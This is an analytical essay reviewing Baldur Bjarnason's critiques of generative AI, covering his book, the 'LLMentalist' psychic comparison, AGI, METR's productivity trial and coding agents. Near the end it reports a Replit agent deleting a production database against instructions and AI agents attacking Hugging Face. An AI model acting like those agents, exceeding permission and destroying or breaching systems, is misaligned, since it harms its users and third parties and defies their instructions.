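In the book, Bjarnason sorts people into true believers, true sceptics and sceptical believers, who think there is something in AI but less than the vendors promise. He considers this last, moderate-sounding position the riskiest. His argument, as he gives it in the interview, runs as follows:

1. If a technology is revolutionary, it grows very fast, attracts fraud and speculation, and soon makes most of its own early products obsolete.
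2. If it only promises to be revolutionary, the same happens, probably on a smaller scale.
3. The early years are therefore dangerous either way. A rational believer experiments but keeps the technology out of the core business until it matures, and a rational sceptic is just as careful.
4. The sceptical believer fears missing out, so he adopts early, and assumes that using the technology in only part of the business limits the risk.
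5. That part comes to depend on something that will soon be outdated, flawed or insecure, and the company lacks the expertise to notice in time.

Bjarnason's comparison is unfair because he presents the believer and the sceptic as rational and the sceptical believer as irrational. A real believer may well rebuild the whole company around a chatbot, and would then have more to lose than someone who put one in customer service. Bjarnason more or less concedes this when he adds that nobody involved in AI is remotely rational at the moment, so "none of this really matters".

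The fifth premise also depends on replacement being expensive. If a company can swap one model for a better one in an afternoon, it loses very little when the old one becomes obsolete, and rapid progress becomes a reason to start early. But some harms outlast the tool. Leaked data stays leaked, bad code stays in the program, and employees may forget how to do the work themselves. The argument therefore holds mainly for uses that carry such risks.

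Waiting also has a cost. Suppose a tool saves a company €20,000 a year and replacing it after two years costs €10,000. Early adoption then gains the company €30,000. A one-in-ten chance of a €400,000 accident would outweigh that gain, since the expected loss is €40,000, but at one in a hundred the expected loss is only €4,000. Bjarnason's book gives examples to show that being first is rarely an advantage in technology. This responds to the fear of missing out, but a company that gains no advantage from being first could still lose €20,000 in savings for every year it waits.

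In a 2025 follow-up post, *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, he again advises waiting until the bubble pops. He argues that users cannot trust their own sense of whether the tools help, and that most of the research is marketing. If so, the €20,000 may be imaginary. But uncertainty about the benefit is not evidence that it is zero, and he does not estimate what people would lose by waiting if he were wrong.

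A narrower version of his advice is still quite sensible: experiment, but do not depend on a tool you cannot evaluate. It also better fits his hopes for the book, since he wrote in 2026 that he had wanted readers to conclude that the technology is useful for a couple of specific purposes, with care. A manager who acted on that conclusion would be adopting AI in part of the business.

### Artificial general intelligence and the pause

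Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can solve problems of any kind, robustly, as people do. On 2 May 2023, Bjarnason published a free extract on it, *Artificial General Intelligence and the bird brains of Silicon Valley*, and described belief in AGI as the biggest risk of generative AI. The subject belongs in a business book because talk of AGI encourages managers to think of a chatbot as a mind and so misjudge what it can do. People readily treat a thing as a person when they do not understand it, when they need to work with it, and when they lack company, and an office chatbot meets all three conditions.

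Bjarnason denies that ChatGPT has a mind. He argues in the essay that words on a page contain no intelligence, and that readers reconstruct the author's thoughts from their own memory and imagination. He says they do the same with ChatGPT's text, although it has no author. At the time, Microsoft researchers had just described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Bjarnason compared their evidence to the evidence for room-temperature fusion.

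His main argument against the "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 comes from animals. Bumblebees, with about half a million neurons, solve puzzles and teach other bees the solutions. GPT-4 is by his estimate a million times more complex, yet it fails when somebody rephrases a problem. He concludes that general reasoning does not emerge from complexity alone, and that training a network on more of the internet will not produce it. In his account, it seems to be built into animals from the start, along with their bodies, hormones and senses.

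Bjarnason's numbers are shaky because he counts a model's parameters as neurons. Parameters are closer to the connections between neurons, and even a bee has a great many of those. The argument still works with a smaller ratio, but a larger problem is that bees show only that a small brain is enough for reasoning, not that a brain is necessary. Bjarnason opens the essay with birds, which match or beat many mammals at reasoning with differently built brains ("similar capabilities; different structure"). He needs a reason why only animals could have structures that support reasoning. His only direct evidence about the models themselves is their failure on reworded problems, which better models could overcome.

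In the essay, Bjarnason accuses AI companies of all but claiming to have created a new form of life. He is more careful in the summary card *Artificial General Intelligence*, where he grants that nobody in the industry claims AGI already exists and objects only that no reliable research shows it is near.

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Bjarnason responded that selling language models for their advertised tasks was like selling Austin Minis to dig drainage ditches, and that even a twenty-year pause would not make a Mini good at digging. This is a fair point about the product, but it does not address the case for a pause. Its supporters mostly feared that future models would be too capable, and did not expect a delay to make the present ones more useful. He does not say whether he opposed a pause.

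Bjarnason does not seem to have written a detailed reply to the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. He calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term for criticism in which people accept vendors' claims at face value and predict disasters from them, and he describes the hopeful and fearful camps as two religions. He worried instead that society would rely on tools that do not work and that fluent machine-written text would ruin online media. The closest he comes to an answer is the bumblebee argument. If it were right, larger language models would not lead to superhuman AI, but other designs still might, and a system could do great damage without anything he would call reasoning. The omission was partly deliberate. In his January 2024 retrospective, also called *The Intelligence Illusion*, he explains that he left the ideology of many people in AI out of the book because describing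 it would have made him look like a conspiracy theorist.

### Later editions and reception

The second edition came out in late November 2024, in a Black Friday sale, with the new subtitle *Why generative models are bad for business*. It has 290 pages, including 38 of references, and is 40 percent longer than the first. Bjarnason had revised the book before but held the revision back because the risks had not changed. He wrote on Mastodon that everything else had changed, and that technology companies worried less about the harm they did and had become a political project. He called what little optimism the first edition had "completely unwarranted". He now thought generative models could never be good for business and might push even a moderately well-run company into a "Boeing-style death spiral".

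The editions suggest that Bjarnason's views on the technology changed, though in 2026 he told a reader that they had stayed roughly the same and that only his views on the industry had hardened. The 2023 card *Introduction* calls both language models and diffusion models "a useful innovation", and one reader quoted in *Praise for my ebooks* found the book "neither pro- nor anti-AI". In a *Newsletter update* from September 2023, he was already reserving his advice on reducing risk for people who had no choice, and telling everyone else to opt out. His list of flaws stayed much the same, but he stopped expecting anyone to fix them.

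A hardcover followed in November 2025, for €45 or $49, through the print-on-demand company Lulu. In *The print edition of The Intelligence Illusion is available for order*, he writes that the book is still accurate because the flaws are fundamental to the design. He says removing them would take a completely new invention, and he believes technology companies, at least American ones, no longer do that kind of work. He offers no evidence there for this last claim, though his prediction that the flaws will remain depends on it.

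The first edition sold fewer copies in its early months than *Out of the Software Crisis*, then continued to sell a few every month, apparently by word of mouth. It appeared on at least three lists of the best books of 2023. The Dutch web developer Hidde de Vries called it excellent in his post *statistical illusion*. Some of the praise on the book's page is less impressive because George Walkley had employed Bjarnason as a consultant, Jeremy Keith was halfway through the book, and Matthias Büchse had skimmed the middle. Better evidence of the book's influence is that the writer John Warner cites its central idea in his own book and in nearly every talk he gives on AI.

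Soon after publication, the New York Times quoted Bjarnason, who felt that the article understated how critical he was. He decided against becoming a pundit. For a few weeks he replied to journalists' requests with a list of people he considered better qualified, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the requests stopped.

The reaction that bothered him most came from managers. He compares it to publishing a warning about lead paint and finding that readers had noticed only that the paint might be five percent cheaper. He complained that some buyers used their new understanding of the risks as an excuse to commit fully to ChatGPT. Their response is frustrating, but it is an understandable way to read a "practical guide" to business risks, since people often study risks in order to take them more safely. The second subtitle is harder to read that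 way.

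## Essays on AI, 2023 to 2026, and how their claims have held up

In a note on 26 May 2023, a month after publishing *The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason suggested a new explanation for why so many people took chatbots for intelligent: ChatGPT's training promoted answers that merely feel accurate, and the AI bubble might rest on "the accidental automation of a carnival psychic con". On 4 July, Bjarnason (2023) announced the full argument, *The LLMentalist Effect*, published on softwarecrisis.dev. In *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*, he recalled working on it for months and repeatedly deciding that it was "too dumb to be true", until his research changed his mind again.

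### The chatbot as psychic

Psychics use cold reading to appear to know about a stranger's life. The technique relies on subjective validation, people's tendency to accept a statement as accurate if it means something to them personally. "You tend to be hard on yourself" fits almost everybody, but most people take it as a description of themselves in particular. This is the Forer effect, or Barnum effect. The psychologist Ray Hyman, quoted on the website 18Forty, wrote that "the client will do the rest" if the psychic makes a plausible case for why the reading should fit.

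Bjarnason had noticed that AI enthusiasts spoke with the same mixture of awe, disbelief and dread as people who had been to a psychic. A blog post by Terence Eden about Forer statements in chatbot replies gave him the connection. He then compared the two step by step:

| Step | Psychic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mostly believers attend | Mostly enthusiasts keep using it |
| Setting | Dim lights, and a warning that the spirits can be vague | Hype, and a warning that these are early days and the model may "hallucinate" |
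| First contact | A guess that probably fits somebody in the row, until somebody reacts | Most users take an answer and leave, but some start a conversation |
| Test | Questions that sound specific but fit many people | A probable reply, which the user takes as a thoughtful response |
| Loop | More guesses, based on the client's answers | More replies, each of which convinces the user further |
| Result | The client remembers an uncanny reading | The user reports that the chatbot can reason |

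Bjarnason doubts that anyone planned this, because the technology industry "just isn't that good at software". He blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Workers rank the model's replies, and a second model learns from the rankings to score new replies during further training. Most of the workers are poorly paid and lack the knowledge and time to check facts, so he thinks they judge by tone and sentence structure. The chatbot therefore learns to sound right, which favours the kinds of statement that psychics use.

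That is a plausible account of how a chatbot could become persuasive without becoming more accurate. But Bjarnason does not count how often chatbots make such statements, or compare workers' rankings with the facts. His references cover only cold reading.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, and it replies that she values security but has outgrown the role. Many employees would say the same of themselves. She supplies the details that make the description fit her, and she will never find out how the other choice would have gone. Her confidence in the advice is therefore poor evidence that it was good. Bjarnason's explanation works well for this case.

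A mathematician who asks an AI system for a proof can check it with Lean, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. A step that only sounds right fails, so subjective validation cannot make an invalid proof pass. AI systems have produced proofs that Lean accepts, including proofs of results that mathematicians had not been able to establish. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

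The argument goes wrong where Bjarnason calls both a psychic's guesses and a chatbot's replies "statistically generic". A psychic's guess works because it would also fit the next client. A chatbot's reply is probable given a particular prompt, and if the prompt contains two pages of somebody's code, the reply may be useless to anyone else. If users swapped replies, the career advice would often still fit, but a repair to one particular program almost never would.

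Bjarnason also offers only two explanations, that the industry has accidentally invented a new kind of mind or that the intelligence is in the mind of the user. A program could also solve hard problems without having a mind. Checked proofs are therefore compatible with his view that chatbots have no minds, but they refute his practical conclusion that leaving analysis or "any other form of reasoning" to a chatbot is equivalent to "phoning a psychic for advice". He does not seem to have responded publicly to the proofs.

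In *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the essay "fantastic". A blogger complained in Freethought Blogs' *A psychic’s con* (2025) that its title primes readers to be sceptical and that some of its opening statements seem designed to close off lines of enquiry. The complaint is fair, and slightly awkward because the essay is itself about setting the scene. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Chatbots Don’t Fool Us, We Fool Ourselves* (2026), the magician Joshua Jay makes the narrower claim that people may fool themselves into believing they are talking to a human. This version survives the Lean test because it concerns only what people believe about the chatbot.

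### Three essays from 2026

In *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (9 February 2026), Bjarnason told a reader that only his views on the industry had hardened. He wrote that details of the technology vary between versions but the fundamental problems remain. Besides the flaws he had listed in his book, he objected to sexual abuse material in training data and output, and to vendors who in his view make it impossible for schools to manage the technology. He accused his peers, especially web developers, of ignoring these harms because they thought the tools would raise their productivity by 5 to 10 percent.

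The only useful product he saw was transcription. The transcripts need a lot of editing but still save a substantial amount of work, provided the model is not OpenAI's Whisper, which invents passages but is being adopted by healthcare providers around the world anyway. Mistakes are fairly easy to find because an editor can compare a transcript with the recording. But the output of other tasks can also be checked, and checked proofs alone make "the only usable tool" too narrow. His warning about Whisper is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the flaws are fundamental. If rival models invent less, the amount of invention depends partly on how a company builds its model, even if no company eliminates it.

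In *The two worlds of programming* (16 March 2026), Bjarnason tries to explain why developers reach opposite conclusions about the same coding tools. He begins in a Bristol bar in late 2000, after the dot-com crash, where some drunk founders offered jobs and stock options to a table of interactive media students. The founders would not describe their idea unless the students signed a non-disclosure agreement. Bjarnason swore at them, a friend asked why he was being difficult, and nobody ever heard from the founders again. He points out that the students whose dot-com employers had collapsed were at home that night, and that those at the table had seen only the good side of the industry.

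He thinks the same division explains the dispute over LLMs. Some developers believe the software industry has kept improving, and others believe it has been in a worsening crisis since at least 2007. Both groups expect LLMs to multiply what the industry already does, so the first expects riches and the second a catastrophe. In his first book he mostly blamed the way companies organise work, but here he blames American finance, which he says took over the industry after the 2007 crash and made quality irrelevant. His example is CrowdStrike, a security company that caused computer outages around the world but whose share price in March 2026 was above its pre-outage peak.

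This lets him accept that enthusiasts "are right" that LLMs make their work easier, though he writes that the work does not matter. It also raises a problem for him, because if ordinary programming is as bad as he says, a tool does not have to be very good to match it. He answers that LLMs magnify the dysfunction "tenfold", but does not say where that figure comes from.

The two camps also leave out people who use the tools and worry about them. Andrew Tridgell, the original author of the file-copying program rsync, told critics of LLMs that they were "out of date" because software engineering had changed dramatically within a few months. Ryabitsev-Prime, who pays for an LLM tool subscription, thanked him and fully agreed that the industry was putting itself in a dangerous position by starting to depend on proprietary suppliers for code that nobody has time to fully understand. Bjarnason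 has written in answer to people like Tridgell that neither camp can say anything to change the other's mind, because they have different worldviews. That may be true of the arguments on social media, but researchers can measure whether a tool saves time.

Bjarnason turned to politics on 14 May in *The old world of tech is dying and the new cannot be born*. He traces his view to the arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov, a programmer whose company had exposed weak copy protection in Adobe's ebook software. The American government continued the case after Adobe withdrew its complaint, and the case ended in an acquittal. Bjarnason concluded that the United States was defending a "technopoly", the critic Neil Postman's term for a culture in which only ideas that support technology count as legitimate.

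He argues that AI depends on this political power more than any earlier technology did, because the power gets data centres built, lets companies infringe copyright and, at least for now, protects them from lawsuits over deaths. He also believes that American dominance ended in 2026 with the war against Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, though he calls the consequences for the industry "anybody's guess".

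Political support probably explains some of the speed of the boom. The claim that the technology depends on it is less convincing, because companies outside the American alliance also build LLMs. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, makes Kimi K3, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) covered in July. A weaker United States might change who sells the models without reducing how much people use them. Nothing has yet properly tested this part of his argument.

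The same essay compares LLMs to leaded petrol. Bjarnason grants that they might benefit individuals with "literally decades of expertise" if nobody else used them, but says the results are catastrophic when everybody does. This is a better argument than his earlier comparison with lead paint, because it holds even if the benefit is real. But leaded petrol harmed other people by polluting the air, and he does not explain how one developer's use of LLMs harms others. It might do so through faulty code in shared libraries, or through the time other people spend reviewing it. He also gives no figures, such as rising defect rates across the industry, to show that the results are catastrophic.

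### Does it make programmers faster?

In December 2023, Bjarnason wrote that it was "completely unproven" that LLMs would create more value than they cost or destroyed, which was a reasonable view at the time. The following April, he described a programmer who had boasted of massive gains but, when asked for a number, reported saving at most half an hour a day, or about 6 percent of an eight-hour day. The programmer spent less than an hour a day on the kind of coding the tool helped with, so even a perfect tool would have saved less than 13 percent. That limit applies only while the tool handles one small part of the job.

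METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects where they averaged five years' experience. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, so they could not save it for the tasks that suited it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

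The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, as Willison reported, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

This result strongly supports one claim in *The LLMentalist Effect*, that users' reports are unreliable evidence of whether these tools work. It fits the leaded petrol essay less well, because the people who slowed down were experts working on code they knew, similar to the group he concedes the tools can help.

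The trial also has limits. One participant, a Google engineer who wrote about it at domenic.me, had been able to try AI coding only on weekend side projects because company policy ruled out most of the leading tools at work. Another, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, had often lost time on social media long after a prompt had finished, though less so during the trial. A third held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

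If many developers hold back such tasks, the trial measures only the tasks where AI matters least and so understates its effect. By February 2026 this kind of selection had become a serious problem for METR. METR said in a statement, quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

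So the 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence about current tools, and METR itself has changed its view. But METR based its new view on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that its own trial had shown to be unreliable. Developers probably get better results from current tools than from those in the trial, but how much better is unknown.

Faster programming may also help a company less than it helps a programmer. In *Fragments*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who argues that AI has greatly reduced the cost of generating things but not the cost of verifying them. Suppose a feature takes two days to write and two to check. If an agent writes it in an hour, the total falls from four days to just over two. But if the generated code is harder to follow and takes three days to check, the saving is less than a quarter.

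In July 2026, according to Fowler, participants at a retreat organised by the consultancy Thoughtworks likewise concluded that verification had replaced writing code as the bottleneck, and that modernising old software was the clearest near-term source of value. These are practitioners' impressions, and Thoughtworks has an interest in selling modernisation work. They support Bjarnason's old complaint that writing code faster does not fix a badly organised project, but not his verdict of May 2026 that LLMs mostly do not work for business, which remains undecided.

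### Agents and the "fundamental" flaws

Coding agents do much more than the assistants Bjarnason reviewed in 2023. They write code, run it, read the errors and try again. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, described agents that had converted its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, another programming language, in a little over three weeks. He objected that the curl project had fixed more than 200 bugs in the same period and that none of the Rust versions had those fixes (quoted in Willison 2026).

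Few teams could rewrite that much code by hand in three weeks, so a gain of 5 to 10 percent no longer sensibly describes what the tools can do on such a task. The rewrites may not be worth having, though. In his 2023 book, Bjarnason considered converting existing code almost free of risk. Stenberg's objection suggests that Bjarnason was too optimistic, since the owners of a converted program have to keep it up to date.

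Agents also fail in ways that a slow assistant could not. In July 2025 a startup founder reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted his production database and ignored requests not to make changes without permission. A year later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was dealing with an attack by AI agents. Willison files the incident, which involved OpenAI, under "accidental cyberattacks". The Hugging Face team wrote that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but not as quickly.

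Both cases support Bjarnason's warnings about security and unpredictable behaviour. The second is also evidence against the idea that the models' abilities are an illusion, because whether an attack gets into a computer does not depend on what anyone believes about the attacker.

His claim that the flaws are fundamental is harder to judge. Models still make things up and agents still overstep their instructions, so his prediction that the flaws would persist has held up so far, but this does not prove that the design makes them permanent. Their persistence also matters less than he assumes, because a company can put other software around the model. If a model writes nine bad proofs and one good one, the proof checker Lean rejects the nine. The Thoughtworks participants described "harness engineering", the work of building this surrounding software, as a discipline in its own right. Considering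 the model together with that software is an example of systems thinking, and although Bjarnason made his name with systems thinking, he mostly judges the model by itself.

No such checker exists for whether a team understands its own program. In August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Florian Herrengt's sketch of a team trying for the fourth time to fix the same bug. The person who worked on the feature does not know where its data comes from and offers to ask Claude, and neither colleague can tell whether the answer is true. The scene may be a composite, but it closely resembles what Naur called the death of a program. It will take years to find out whether agents can maintain such programs without anyone understanding them. The Rust versions of curl should provide good evidence, because anyone can count how many of the original project's later fixes they pick up.
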